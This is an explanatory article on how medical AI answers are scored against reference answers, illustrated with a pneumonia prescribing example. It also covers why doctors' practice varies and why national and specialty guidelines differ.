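# Why medical questions admit several defensible answers, and how to score them fairly

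## How a medical answer is marked against a reference

Researchers test medical AI systems by asking them questions and comparing each reply with an answer prepared beforehand, called the reference answer. Scoring a reply by how well it matches is called reference-based evaluation. This method suits questions with a single correct answer, such as which nerve runs through the carpal tunnel. Treatment questions are harder to score this way because doctors in different countries, or in the same country a few years apart, recommend different things for the same patient. A reply that follows one good source can therefore fail to match a reference answer that came from another.

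Community-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection that a person catches outside hospital, shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose a question describes an otherwise healthy adult with a mild case who will stay at home, and asks what to prescribe. It mentions no allergy, no virus test and no country. The reference answer is one word, "amoxicillin", the name of a common penicillin. Five AI systems reply:

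- "amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days"
- "amoxicillin 1 g three times daily"
- "doxycycline"
- "an oral antibiotic"
- "ciprofloxacin"

### What the pneumonia guidelines support

A guideline is a set of recommendations for care published by a professional society or health authority. In Britain the authority is NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and its current guideline is *Pneumonia* (2025). Doctors there judge severity partly by a score that gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Patients who score 0 have a less than 1% risk of dying within 30 days. NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to primary care)*, a short summary for family doctors, classes these patients as low severity and keeps them in the care of their local practice.

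American doctors have to read two documents together when treating community-acquired pneumonia. The first is the 2019 joint guideline from the American Thoracic Society (ATS) and the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), which *Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Armstrong, 2020) summarises for family doctors. The second is the ATS update, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (Jones, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), which covers only four questions: lung ultrasound, antibiotics for patients who test positive for a virus, length of treatment, and steroids. The choice of drug therefore still rests on the 2019 guideline.

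| Answer | Britain (NICE) | United States (ATS and IDSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days | The first-choice regimen exactly | Right drug, half the listed dose; since 2025 the ATS suggests a shorter course for stable patients |
| Amoxicillin 1 g three times daily | Acceptable: NICE lists 500 mg and adds that doctors can go higher | The listed regimen |
| Doxycycline | Only for penicillin allergy, or where amoxicillin is unsuitable | A listed option for healthy adults |
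| An oral antibiotic | Correct as far as it goes; no drug named | Correct as far as it goes; no drug named |
| Ciprofloxacin | Absent from the list for adults | Absent from the list for outpatients |

The doxycycline row is where the two countries differ. NICE keeps the drug in reserve for cases such as when the doctor suspects one of the less usual bacteria. The American panel lists it beside amoxicillin, but gives amoxicillin a strong recommendation and doxycycline a conditional one, meaning that the panel expects informed patients or doctors may reasonably choose otherwise. As Armstrong reports, randomised trials give little evidence that any one regimen beats the others, so the choice depends on local resistance and on the patient's allergies and other illnesses. Even a system that answered "doxycycline" with a dose would have to choose which country's dose to give. NICE's course is 200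 mg on the first day and 100 mg a day for four more, 600 mg in all. The American dose is 100 mg twice a day, or 1,000 mg over the same five days.

Neither guideline supports the fifth answer, ciprofloxacin, which is a fluoroquinolone. The American guideline allows three other fluoroquinolones (levofloxacin, moxifloxacin and gemifloxacin), but only for outpatients with other illnesses such as diabetes or chronic heart disease, and this patient has none. NICE reserves levofloxacin for severe pneumonia in people allergic to penicillin, and includes a warning from the British drug regulator about disabling and possibly irreversible side effects.

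The recent change is to the length of treatment. The 2019 rule was at least five days for every regimen. Jones and colleagues now suggest fewer than five days, with a minimum of three, for outpatients who have reached clinical stability. The recommendation is conditional. Fifteen of the 16 panel members voted for it, and they graded the evidence as low quality. In the American Thoracic Society's announcement, *Treatment with Antibiotics and Steroids in Adults with Pneumonia Addressed in Latest* (2025), Julio Ramirez, who co-led the panel, said that doctors need to tailor the length to the individual. A five-day course, previously the American minimum, is now longer than the panel usually suggests for these patients, but a doctor can still justify it. NICE also shortened a course from five days to three in 2025, but only for children aged three months to 11 years. The course for British adults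 is still five days.

American doctors have an agreed position for this patient, even though the IDSA did not endorse the 2025 update. Klompas, Al-Hasan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) Position Statement* that the society accepted eight of the ten recommendations, including all of those on length of treatment. It objected to giving antibiotics routinely to two groups of virus-positive patients (outpatients with other illnesses and hospital patients whose pneumonia is not severe). The process did not allow it to endorse the other recommendations separately.

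One recommendation that both societies accept could count against the reference answer, "amoxicillin". If an otherwise healthy outpatient tests positive for a respiratory virus, the ATS panel suggests prescribing no antibiotic. NICE tells doctors to offer an antibiotic for community-acquired pneumonia, and not to run microbiological tests routinely in mild cases. The example question doesn't mention a virus test, but if it included a positive result, American guidance would lean against amoxicillin.

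None of these bodies considers its recommendations compulsory. NICE states that applying them is "not mandatory". Jones and colleagues go further and ask anyone evaluating clinicians' actions not to apply the recommendations "by rote or in a blanket fashion". They had courts, insurers and review committees in mind, but a test that accepts only one line of a guideline as correct comes close to doing the same.

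### Models, benchmarks and the people who write the answers

The systems under test are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model replies in free text, and may phrase the same advice differently each time, add a dose nobody asked for, or give only general advice. A model could give answers like any of the five pneumonia answers.

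A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The comparison is fair because every model faces the same questions and the same marking, but any flaw in a reference answer counts against every model that disagrees with it. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gathered 30 medical benchmarks into one suite and ran 61 models through it. Their account shows that marking a model's reply involves many small decisions.

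Reference answers come from official examination keys, existing sources or experts. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares five collections of clinical questions, including its own. Two extracted their reference answers from existing sources and three relied on experts. The study used K-QA, a set of questions that real patients typed into a health app, with answers curated by a team of doctors. The doctors' answers averaged 106 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same questions, even though the researchers had told the models to keep to the length of the doctors' longest answer.

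A reference answer can depend on the country and year in which it was written. An American doctor who wrote "amoxicillin 1 g three times daily for at least five days" as a reference answer in 2020 was following the guideline then in force. By late 2025 the five-day minimum was out of date, but a benchmark keeps the old answer until someone updates it.

### Four ways of marking

Multiple choice is the simplest method, and MedQA is a widely used example. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination from real and mock exams freely available online, along with larger sets from mainland China and Taiwan. Many of the questions describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the most appropriate treatment. The researchers deleted one wrong option at random from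 each US question, leaving four options, only one of which counts as right. One question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning on urination. The options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin, and the answer marked correct is nitrofurantoin.

The writer of a multiple-choice question can exclude rival answers by choosing which options to list beside the key. If the options are amoxicillin, ciprofloxacin and two plainly unsuitable drugs, only one is defensible. If doxycycline is also listed, an American doctor could argue for two. Test-takers don't have to give a dose or length of treatment, and they can't answer just "an oral antibiotic". Jin and colleagues had two doctors check a sample of their questions against 18 standard textbooks, which contained enough evidence to answer 88% of the US ones. That is reassuring about most of the keys, but support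 for the keyed option does not rule out support for another.

Marking can go wrong even with multiple-choice questions. Warner and colleagues found in early trials that models lost marks for correct choices because they ignored the requested format. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short reply. They therefore built a marking function that accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. Some models, especially small ones, also changed their answers when the options came in a different order. The best method of 2020 got 36.7% of the US questions right, while the models in the *Medmarks* suite, many of them small, averaged about 78%. As scores rise, doubtful answers in the key matter more, because they account for a larger share of the marks models have yet to gain.

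**Word overlap** was a common way to mark free text before strong language models existed. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. A long reply to a short reference scores low because most of its words have no match. Against the one-word reference "amoxicillin", the first pneumonia answer matches one word out of nine. "Doxycycline", "an oral antibiotic" and "ciprofloxacin" all score zero, although the American guideline lists doxycycline and neither guideline lists ciprofloxacin. Warner and colleagues note that overlap measures also fail on abbreviations and synonyms, so a doctor's "TID" gets no credit against "three times daily". Later measures such as BERTScore use a smaller language model to compare the meanings of words, which helps with synonyms, but they lack the medical knowledge to tell an acceptable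 substitute from a dangerous one.

**An LLM judge** has some of that knowledge. It is a large language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then grades the reply according to written instructions. It would very probably detect that both amoxicillin answers contain the reference answer and add a dose. Warner and colleagues mark their open-ended benchmarks this way, mostly with two judges from different companies, so that one model's bias does not determine the result.

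A judge instructed to check for agreement with the reference answer should mark the reply "doxycycline" wrong, but it may mark it right if it draws on what it has learned about American practice. In a footnote, Warner and colleagues describe an unanticipated "benefit and issue": some new models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers. The score then no longer measures agreement with the reference alone, and a reader of the final percentage cannot tell how often the judge overruled the reference. A different judge may also mark "doxycycline" differently, even though the question, reference answer and reply are the same.

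**A rubric** replaces the single stored answer with a list of criteria, often weighted, which a grader checks one by one. The leading medical example is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped build it, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test. Each conversation has its own criteria, and there are more than 48,000 in all. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy; the rest cover context awareness, communication and instruction following. Some conversations involve care in different parts of the world, and others involve uncertainty or missing information that the model should ask about.

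In HealthBench, physicians attach points to each criterion, positive for things a reply should include and negative for things it should avoid. An LLM judge then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, which can take 10 to 20 checks for one conversation. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. HealthBench also has a smaller version that keeps only 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, which suggests its makers expected them to disagree about others.

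For the pneumonia patient, a physician's rubric might award points for naming a suitable first-line drug, for giving the dose and length of treatment, and for advising when to seek help, and subtract points for a drug that neither guideline supports. It could score doxycycline above ciprofloxacin and give "an oral antibiotic" a little credit. But this depends on how the criteria are worded. A criterion that reads "recommends amoxicillin" works like the one-word reference, and a model that suggests doxycycline loses those points just as it would on a multiple-choice test.

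Choosing a scoring method therefore cannot settle what the marks should reward. A doctor in Chicago would routinely prescribe doxycycline for this patient, but a doctor in Leeds would need a reason to. One amoxicillin answer gives twice the dose of the other, but a national guideline supports each. "An oral antibiotic" doesn't conflict with any recommendation for the patient as described, but it is too vague for a pharmacist to fill and would even allow ciprofloxacin. Which of the five answers deserve credit depends on whether the marks reward agreement with the stored word, support from a guideline (and then whose), or what would happen to a patient who followed the advice.

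## Why doctors and guidelines differ

Similar patients often receive different care depending on their doctor, hospital or country. Health researchers call this practice variation, and they were measuring it long before anyone tested an AI system on medical questions. Much of what they know about its causes comes from studying tonsil removal in children.

### Tonsils in England and Vermont

In 1938 a British doctor, J. Alison Glover, published a comparison of how often schoolchildren in different districts had their tonsils out. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 studies of the subject, starting with Glover's. Between 1932 and 1936, the rate in the highest district was about 13 times the rate in the lowest. In figures Glover published ten years later, covering 1936 to 1938, the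 rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% of all schoolchildren.

The children lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses, so Glover attributed the gap to medical opinion, which could vary widely at the time. Many doctors believed that an infection in one spot could cause disease anywhere in the body, and they removed tonsils to treat rheumatism, kidney disease, loss of appetite and bedwetting. The theory lost influence after antibiotics arrived.

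In the early 1970s John Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, was directing a state health programme in Vermont. He and Alan Gittelsohn collected hospital records community by community. *Doctor Wennberg's Uncertainty Principle* (Dentzer, 1991), a magazine profile, puts the tonsillectomy figures for people under 16 at 7% in Middlebury and 65% in Morrisville. According to Mahar's *Braveheart*, Wennberg's own children went to school in Waterbury, where 20% of children had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, but the children would have gone to school in Stowe, where the figure was 70%, if the family had lived about 100 yards further north. Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, took the differences across Vermont as a sign of "considerable uncertainty about the effectiveness" of many health services.

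The Vermont team looked for other explanations, but interviews around the state turned up no evidence that parents in some towns were demanding the operation. Fees did not seem to be the motive in Morrisville, where the five doctors who removed most of the tonsils sincerely thought it was good medicine. Dentzer reports that they were astounded to learn how much their practice differed from their colleagues', read up on the subject and resolved to operate less.

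Hernia repairs and hospital admissions for heart attack ran at similar rates from place to place, while rates of hysterectomy and back surgery varied as widely as those of tonsillectomy. *Small-Area Variations in the Use of Common Surgical Procedures* (McPherson, Wennberg and colleagues, 1982) compared seven operations across parts of New England, Norway and the English West Midlands. How much a rate varied between areas depended more on the operation than on the country. Rates differ little from place to place when doctors agree on when to treat, as they broadly do for hernias.

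Rates also differ within a single town. A Scottish study of the 1960s, which van Munster and colleagues include, found 10.4 tonsil operations a year per 1,000 children in one region and 13.0 in another. Within regions, rates ranged much more widely, from 6.2 to 15.8. Its author, the sociologist Michael Bloor, traced the variation to differences in how specialists assessed children and reached decisions, according to *Regarding ‘The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy’* (Dwyer-Hemmings, 2021).

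A ratio of the highest rate to the lowest can exaggerate the differences, because a small district may simply have had an odd year. In an English atlas of 2012, tonsillectomy rates varied sixfold, but less than threefold once the highest and lowest rates were left out. Researchers therefore also calculate a "systematic component of variation", which removes the part that chance would produce:

1. For each district, work out how many operations to expect from the number, age and sex of its residents.
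2. Take the gap between the actual and expected numbers, divide it by the expected number, and square the result.
3. Subtract 1 divided by the expected number, which is roughly what chance adds.
4. Average over all the districts and multiply by 100.

A district with 100 expected operations and 150 actual ones adds 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 to the average. A district with four expected and six actual has the same proportional gap but adds 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A final figure below 3 indicates little variation, and one above 5 suggests that doctors' styles differ. French tonsillectomies from 2008 to 2010 scored 7.6, which was less variation than in England or the United States.

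### Wennberg's three kinds of care

Wennberg later founded the Dartmouth Atlas, which maps the care of older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, across 306 hospital regions. *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) sorts that care into three categories because each has different causes of variation and different remedies.

Effective care covers treatments that trials or well-designed cohort studies (which follow groups of patients over time) have shown to work, and that involve no serious trade-off for the patient. Nearly every eligible patient should get them, so a low rate means that doctors are undertreating patients. Wennberg's example is beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, given to patients leaving hospital after a heart attack. Across the 37 regions that contained America's 50 top-ranked heart hospitals, the share of ideal candidates who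 received them ranged from under 40% to 83%.

Most of the trials behind that example predate the routine use of stents to reopen blocked arteries. In 2024 Yndigegn and colleagues published REDUCE-AMI, a trial of beta blockers in about 5,000 patients whose hearts still pumped normally after a heart attack. In the trial, 7.9% of the patients on beta blockers died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A doctor who left the drug out in 2002 was neglecting proven care, but a doctor can now defend leaving it out for this group of patients.

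Preference-sensitive care covers conditions with two or more medically acceptable options, where the choice should depend on what the patient wants. A woman with early breast cancer can have the tumour removed (lumpectomy) or the whole breast (mastectomy). A man with early prostate cancer can choose surgery, radiation or watchful waiting, which means monitoring the disease and treating it only if it progresses. Wennberg argues that in practice the doctor's opinion usually decides. Boston and New Haven, two cities with famous medical schools and similar populations, had almost the same overall rate of surgery but very different mixes of operations. New Haven residents were more than twice as likely to have a coronary bypass, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid artery in the neck and 50% more likely to get a new hip.

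Supply-sensitive care is largely about how often a patient with a chronic illness sees a specialist, has a test or goes into hospital, which medical textbooks rarely discuss. Doctors tend to fill their appointment books, so if a region has twice as many cardiologists for the same number of patients, each patient comes back about twice as often. Wennberg compared the regions around the 50 hospitals with the best reputations for geriatric and palliative care. In the last six months of life, patients had fewer than four specialist consultations each in the lowest region and 23 in the highest. People in the high-use regions did not live longer.

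A medical test can include all three kinds of question. "Should this patient have a flu vaccine?" usually has one answer. "Lumpectomy or mastectomy?" has two defensible answers until the patient states a preference. Trials may not answer "When should she come back to the heart clinic?", and a doctor who replies "in three months" may be following the custom of a region with many cardiologists.

### When a difference is warranted

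Wennberg defines variation in care as unwarranted when neither the type and severity of illness nor patients' preferences can explain it. Because nobody measures illness and preference perfectly, researchers count variation as unwarranted when it comes from differences in illness or preference that they failed to measure.

Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016) separated the effect of patients from the effect of place by following Medicare patients who moved house. A patient who moved from a low-use region to a high-use one would quickly start to receive as much care as the new neighbours if local medical habits explained all the variation, and would receive the same care as before if the patient's own health and wishes explained it. They estimated that patients accounted for 40% to 50% of the geographic variation. This seriously weakens the idea that regional differences are mostly waste,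 although it concerns the total amount of care and doesn't show which operations were justified.

When surgeons in a region operate more because patients there prefer surgery, whether the extra operations are warranted depends on where that preference came from. The definition counts them as warranted regardless, but prostate surgery in Maine shows why the source matters.

Many older men have a benign enlargement of the prostate that makes it hard to pass urine. In some Maine communities more than half of men had surgery for it by the age of 85, and in others only 15% did. Dentzer reports that some urologists recommended early surgery to prevent the condition from progressing to kidney disease. Others thought that this seldom happened and that most men could wait. A man whose urologist held the preventive view would reasonably have asked for the operation. Wennberg's group then pooled data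 on patients' outcomes and modelled the choice for 70-year-olds. Immediate surgery shortened life by about a month on average, but it added nearly three months once the model also counted relief from symptoms. The operation could therefore be well worth having to relieve symptoms, but not as prevention.

The group later made a video in which patients described both choices, including side effects such as incontinence. Of 284 men who watched it at one health plan in Denver, all but about 30 decided to wait. There was no comparison group, so the figure can't show how many men the video dissuaded from surgery. But Wennberg also cites trials of similar decision aids in which informed patients chose differently from patients who had the usual consultation. A region's preference for surgery may therefore come from its surgeons, who pass it on to their patients.

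Suppose that 40 in every 100 men would still choose surgery when well informed, and that the region's surgeons operate on exactly 40 in every 100. The rate matches what the men want, but the surgeons may have operated on the wrong men. If they chose patients without asking what each man wanted, then on average only 16 of the 40 operations would go to men who wanted one. The other 24 would go to men who would have declined, and 24 men who wanted surgery would miss out. In total, 48 in every 100 men would get care they didn't want.

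Patients' preferences also depend on what care is available. Lumpectomy is usually followed by a course of radiotherapy, so a woman who lives three hours from the nearest radiotherapy clinic may sensibly choose mastectomy. Her choice is informed and her doctor should respect it, though she might choose differently if a clinic were closer. Health planners could therefore call her region's high mastectomy rate unwarranted even if every doctor there was treating patients correctly.

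A regional rate cannot show whether a given patient got the right treatment, or even what the right rate would be. In Australia, tonsillectomy rates differed 6.5-fold between areas, and *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* gives the same caution about small-area comparisons. The choice for a single patient should be judged by whether the illness, the evidence and the patient's informed wishes support it.

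### Where the trials run out

Professional societies write guidelines partly to reduce this kind of variation. Van Munster and colleagues expected stricter criteria to have narrowed regional differences in tonsil surgery, but found no evidence that they had. One reason is that doctors do not always follow guidelines. Another is that guidelines conflict, even though their writers read much the same research.

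How often guidelines conflict depends on the field. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, collected 30 situations in brain and spine imaging where an American society and one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe as a whole gave contradictory advice on whether to scan, which scan to use, when, or with what technique. Because the researchers were looking for conflicts, the 30 cases show that conflicts are easy to find but not what share of all recommendations conflict.

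Doctors and guidelines differ most often because the evidence is thin. In 2019, Fanaroff and colleagues reviewed the evidence behind recommendations in American and European heart guidelines. Cardiology has more large trials than most of medicine, yet only 8.5% of the 2,930 American recommendations and 14.2% of the 3,399 European ones rested on more than one randomised trial or an equivalent pooled analysis. About 42% of the American recommendations and 55% of the European ones had the lowest grade of evidence, which mostly means expert opinion. A committee without trial evidence still has to advise doctors, so it uses its own judgement, and another committee may judge differently.

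Even a trial that everyone accepts leaves questions open. Tonsillectomy guidelines in several countries build on a 1984 study of severely affected children, whose entry rules became the "Paradise criteria": at least seven bouts of tonsillitis in the past year, or somewhat fewer per year for two or three years. The study was small, some children switched between treatment groups, and everyone knew who had had surgery. Two later trials of less severely affected children found that surgery had no major benefit over waiting.

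In 2020, a child with six bouts of tonsillitis in the past year and hardly any before that could be considered for surgery in the Netherlands but not in Denmark. Van Munster and colleagues report that the Danish guideline limited surgery for recurrent tonsillitis to children who met the criteria as a minimum. The Dutch guideline had the same criteria but also advised doctors to consider surgery for children with four to six bouts a year. The research does not establish seven bouts as the exact cutoff. The Danish committee kept to the children in whom the study had shown a benefit, while the Dutch committee allowed for a child just outside that group who might also benefit.

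Committees also weigh the same facts differently. A patient with a suspected stroke needs a brain scan at once, and doctors must choose between CT, which is faster, and MRI, which shows more. Bazerbachi and colleagues explain that American protocols put CT first because it quickly rules out bleeding, which lets doctors give a clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean hospitals favour early MRI, which helps them identify the cause and predict recovery. The two sides disagree about whether a better picture is worth a few minutes' delay, and their hospitals have organised ambulances, staff and equipment accordingly. An American doctor who chose MRI first in a hospital without a free scanner would give worse care than either guideline intends.

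### Stomach cancer and fragile bones, by country

Treatment of stomach cancer differs between East Asia and the West, partly because of how common the disease is in each. In *Korea, Japan, Europe, and the United States*, Stroobant, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared the guidelines of all four. The guidelines agree on basic principles but differ on whether to give chemotherapy before surgery, which early tumours a doctor can remove through an endoscope (a flexible tube passed down the throat), and how many of the surrounding lymph nodes the surgeon should remove.

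Stomach cancer is common in Korea and Japan, and both countries screen for it. Korea offers a test every two years from the age of 40. Doctors there find many tumours while they are small, so they have had far more practice at removing them through an endoscope. Europe and the United States have no general screening, and patients tend to arrive with symptoms and a more advanced tumour. Guideline committees there have more reason to recommend chemotherapy first to shrink it.

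How a trial's results apply can depend on local surgeons' experience. Japanese surgeons have long removed a wide field of lymph nodes when operating for stomach cancer. When Dutch surgeons tested this wider operation in a trial that began in 1989, 10% of patients died in hospital, against 4% after the narrower operation. For some years, a Dutch committee and a Japanese one could correctly draw opposite conclusions from that trial, because their surgeons had different experience with the operation. European surgeons have since improved their results and now recommend the wider operation in specialist centres.

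When a stomach tumour has grown into the muscle of the stomach wall and perhaps reached nearby lymph nodes, but no further, a British team would normally give chemotherapy before and after surgery. In Japan the usual plan is to operate first and then give chemotherapy, often with a tablet called S-1. Each plan has support from trials run mostly on patients in the region that adopted it. American regulators have not approved S-1, so an American panel might be unable to recommend it for routine use even if it found every Japanese trial convincing.

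Countries can also differ in how they decide whom to treat for osteoporosis, the thinning of the bones. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) compares a 2020 American guideline with the one for German-speaking countries. Both are meant to identify people likely to break a bone. Under the American guideline, doctors combine a bone density scan with FRAX, a calculator that uses about ten facts such as age, weight and smoking. Doctors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland use bone density, age, sex and any of about 50 other risk factors.

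The two methods will agree for many patients, but they can disagree about someone like an older woman with slightly low bone density who has fallen twice in the past year. The German-speaking societies' tool includes falls in its calculation. The standard FRAX calculator has no entry for them, so the American doctor must use judgement to account for them. The percentages aren't comparable either, because FRAX estimates risk over ten years, while the German-speaking societies switched in their 2023 edition to the risk of a hip or spine fracture over three. A 6% risk could therefore be reassuring on the ten-year scale but a reason for treatment on the three-year one.

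Bui and colleagues call these differences subtle rather than fundamental, and take them as evidence that social and economic conditions shape guidelines along with science. That seems right for the choice of calculator, since one with 50 extra risk factors suits a health system in which doctors have the time and records to fill it in.

### Blood sugar, by specialty

Doctors in different specialties can disagree even when they work in the same country and read the same trials. According to Mahar, Wennberg noticed in the 1970s that the children of Californian paediatricians had fewer tonsillectomies than the children of other doctors. The paediatricians probably had a lower opinion of the operation, since Wennberg doubted that their children were healthier.

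American guidelines for type 2 diabetes, for example, set different blood sugar targets. Doctors track the disease with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. The American Diabetes Association (ADA), whose guidelines come largely from diabetes specialists, sets a goal of below 7% for many adults. The American College of Physicians (ACP), the society of internal medicine doctors, advised in 2018 that most patients should aim for between 7% and 8%, and repeated the range in its 2024 guideline on newer diabetes drugs. The ACP also advises doctors to consider cutting back treatment if HbA1c falls below 6.5%.

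Both societies had the same large trials to work from. Tight control reduced some damage to small blood vessels, mainly in the kidneys and eyes. Much of the gain was in laboratory measurements rather than in blindness or kidney failure, which take many years to develop. Tight control also caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. In the ACCORD trial, doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in one group and 7% to 7.9% in the other. They stopped the intensive treatment early because 257 patients in the first group had died, compared with 203 in the second.

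The ACP gave most weight to these harms, along with the cost and burden of extra drugs. The ADA objected in 2018 that the ACP had undervalued the benefits of early tight control, some of which lasted for years after the trials ended. Both arguments are strong, but for different patients. A newly diagnosed 45-year-old has decades to benefit from healthier kidneys, whereas an 80-year-old may not live long enough to benefit but could faint from low blood sugar and break a hip at any time. Newer drugs that rarely cause low blood sugar have since weakened part of the ACP's case, because doctors in ACCORD relied heavily on insulin and older tablets.

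The two societies disagree less than their numbers suggest, because both tell doctors to adjust the goal to the patient. The difference matters most when a patient's HbA1c falls between the two numbers. A 60-year-old at 7.4% has missed the ADA's usual goal, so a specialist may add a drug, but the same result meets the ACP's goal, so a general internist may leave the treatment unchanged.

### Committees and calendars

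The way a committee works also affects what it recommends. Stroobant and colleagues found that the four sets of stomach cancer guidelines differ considerably in how their writers draft them, add new treatments and review the result. NICE committees have to consider whether a treatment is worth its cost to the National Health Service, and many American panels don't. Some panels vote and others discuss until nobody objects. Procedure can make the written disagreement wider than the one between the doctors, as it did with the American pneumonia update.

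Guidelines can also differ because societies revise them on different schedules. The ADA reissues its standards every year, while other societies may leave a guideline in place for five years or more. Two current guidelines may therefore disagree for a time only because one was revised after a large trial and the other before it.

Occasionally a recommendation is completely reversed. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should eat no peanuts until the age of three. The advice rested on a plausible theory and little direct evidence, and the academy withdrew it in 2008. In 2015 Du Toit and colleagues published LEAP, a trial of 640 babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. Half of them ate peanut foods regularly and half avoided them. By the age of five, about 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with about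 3% of those who ate them. Since 2017 American guidance has been to give such babies peanut foods as early as four to six months, after a doctor has considered an allergy test.

A paediatrician who told parents in 2001 to wait until their child was three before introducing peanuts was following the best advice available. Giving the same advice today would increase the child's risk of peanut allergy. Most revisions to guidelines are less drastic, such as the recent change to the recommended length of pneumonia treatment. A recommendation's age therefore does not show whether it is now wrong or merely out of favour. That depends on what replaced it and how strong the new evidence is.

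### Doctors who disagree with themselves

Each of these causes gives a doctor a reason that another doctor could examine. The internist who follows the ACP's guidance can explain why 7.4% is good enough, and would reach the same judgment next month. Doctors also sometimes disagree without any such reason.

Van Munster and colleagues describe an exercise from a 1958 article in which doctors chose 61% of 1,000 schoolchildren for tonsillectomy. Other doctors then re-examined the children who had not been chosen, and after three such rounds the total had reached 94%. The doctors must have picked, on average, a little under half of the remaining children in each round. If they had consistently applied a shared standard, the first re-examination would have found almost nobody who needed the operation. They seem instead to have expected roughly half of any group of children to need it.

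A single doctor can also judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this occasion noise in *Noise* (2021), and list fatigue, mood and the previous case among its causes. Kahneman had earlier reported that experienced radiologists contradicted themselves about 20% of the time when asked twice whether the same chest X-ray was normal. The X-ray, the patient's wishes and the guideline don't change between viewings, so at least one of the two readings must be mistaken.

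Principled disagreement and noise can look identical in a single survey. Suppose ten doctors consider the patient with an HbA1c of 7.4%, and five would add a drug. Five might follow the ADA and five the ACP, all with settled views, or all ten might be undecided and equally likely to give either answer. A researcher can tell the two apart by putting the case to the same doctors a few weeks later, without reminding them of their first answers. Settled doctors will give the same answers and reasons, and about half of the undecided ones will switch.

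## What makes a medical answer defensible

A defensible answer is one that a competent body of clinicians could justify from current evidence for this patient in this setting. Whether an answer is defensible doesn't depend on how the doctor reached it. If a doctor adds a drug almost at random for the patient with an HbA1c of 7.4%, the doctor has decided badly, but the answer is still defensible because the American Diabetes Association could give good reasons for it. This definition works well for scoring AI systems, because nobody can be sure that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

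A defensible answer must fit the current evidence, the patient and the setting. It can't rely on advice that later research has overturned, even if that advice was sound ten years ago. It can't recommend a drug to which the patient is allergic, however many guidelines list it, or a scan that the hospital can't perform in time.

### Correct, best, customary, or in line with a guideline

A defensible answer can turn out to be incorrect. In *Maynard*, an English case of the 1980s, two consultants thought that a woman probably had tuberculosis but could not exclude Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They carried out an exploratory operation before the tuberculosis test came back. She did have tuberculosis, and the operation damaged a nerve that controls the voice. The case summary *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* quotes Lord Scarman's judgment that showing afterwards that a patient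 never needed the operation is not enough to prove negligence, if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision at the time. Conversely, a doctor who guesses tuberculosis from a cough alone may be correct but unable to justify the diagnosis.

Doctors sometimes lack a settled standard of correctness. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by checking whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. Experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently, and Gitau argues that when two of them disagree, neither is "simply wrong", because their profession has never fully written down the standard they share. This argument is persuasive for borderline cells but much less so for a broken wrist.

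The best answer is the one that would do the patient the most good. American doctors starting treatment for high blood pressure can choose among several classes of drug, including thiazide diuretics and calcium-channel blockers. One of them will probably suit a given patient best, but the doctor often can't tell which without trying them, so several first choices are defensible.

Customary care is what most doctors do, and it can differ from defensible care. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) cites a finding from the 1990s that only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of blood tests a year. Few doctors would have tried to justify this custom of testing too little. Conversely, a paediatrician who advised peanut foods for a high-risk baby in the weeks after the LEAP trial appeared had excellent evidence for breaking with custom.

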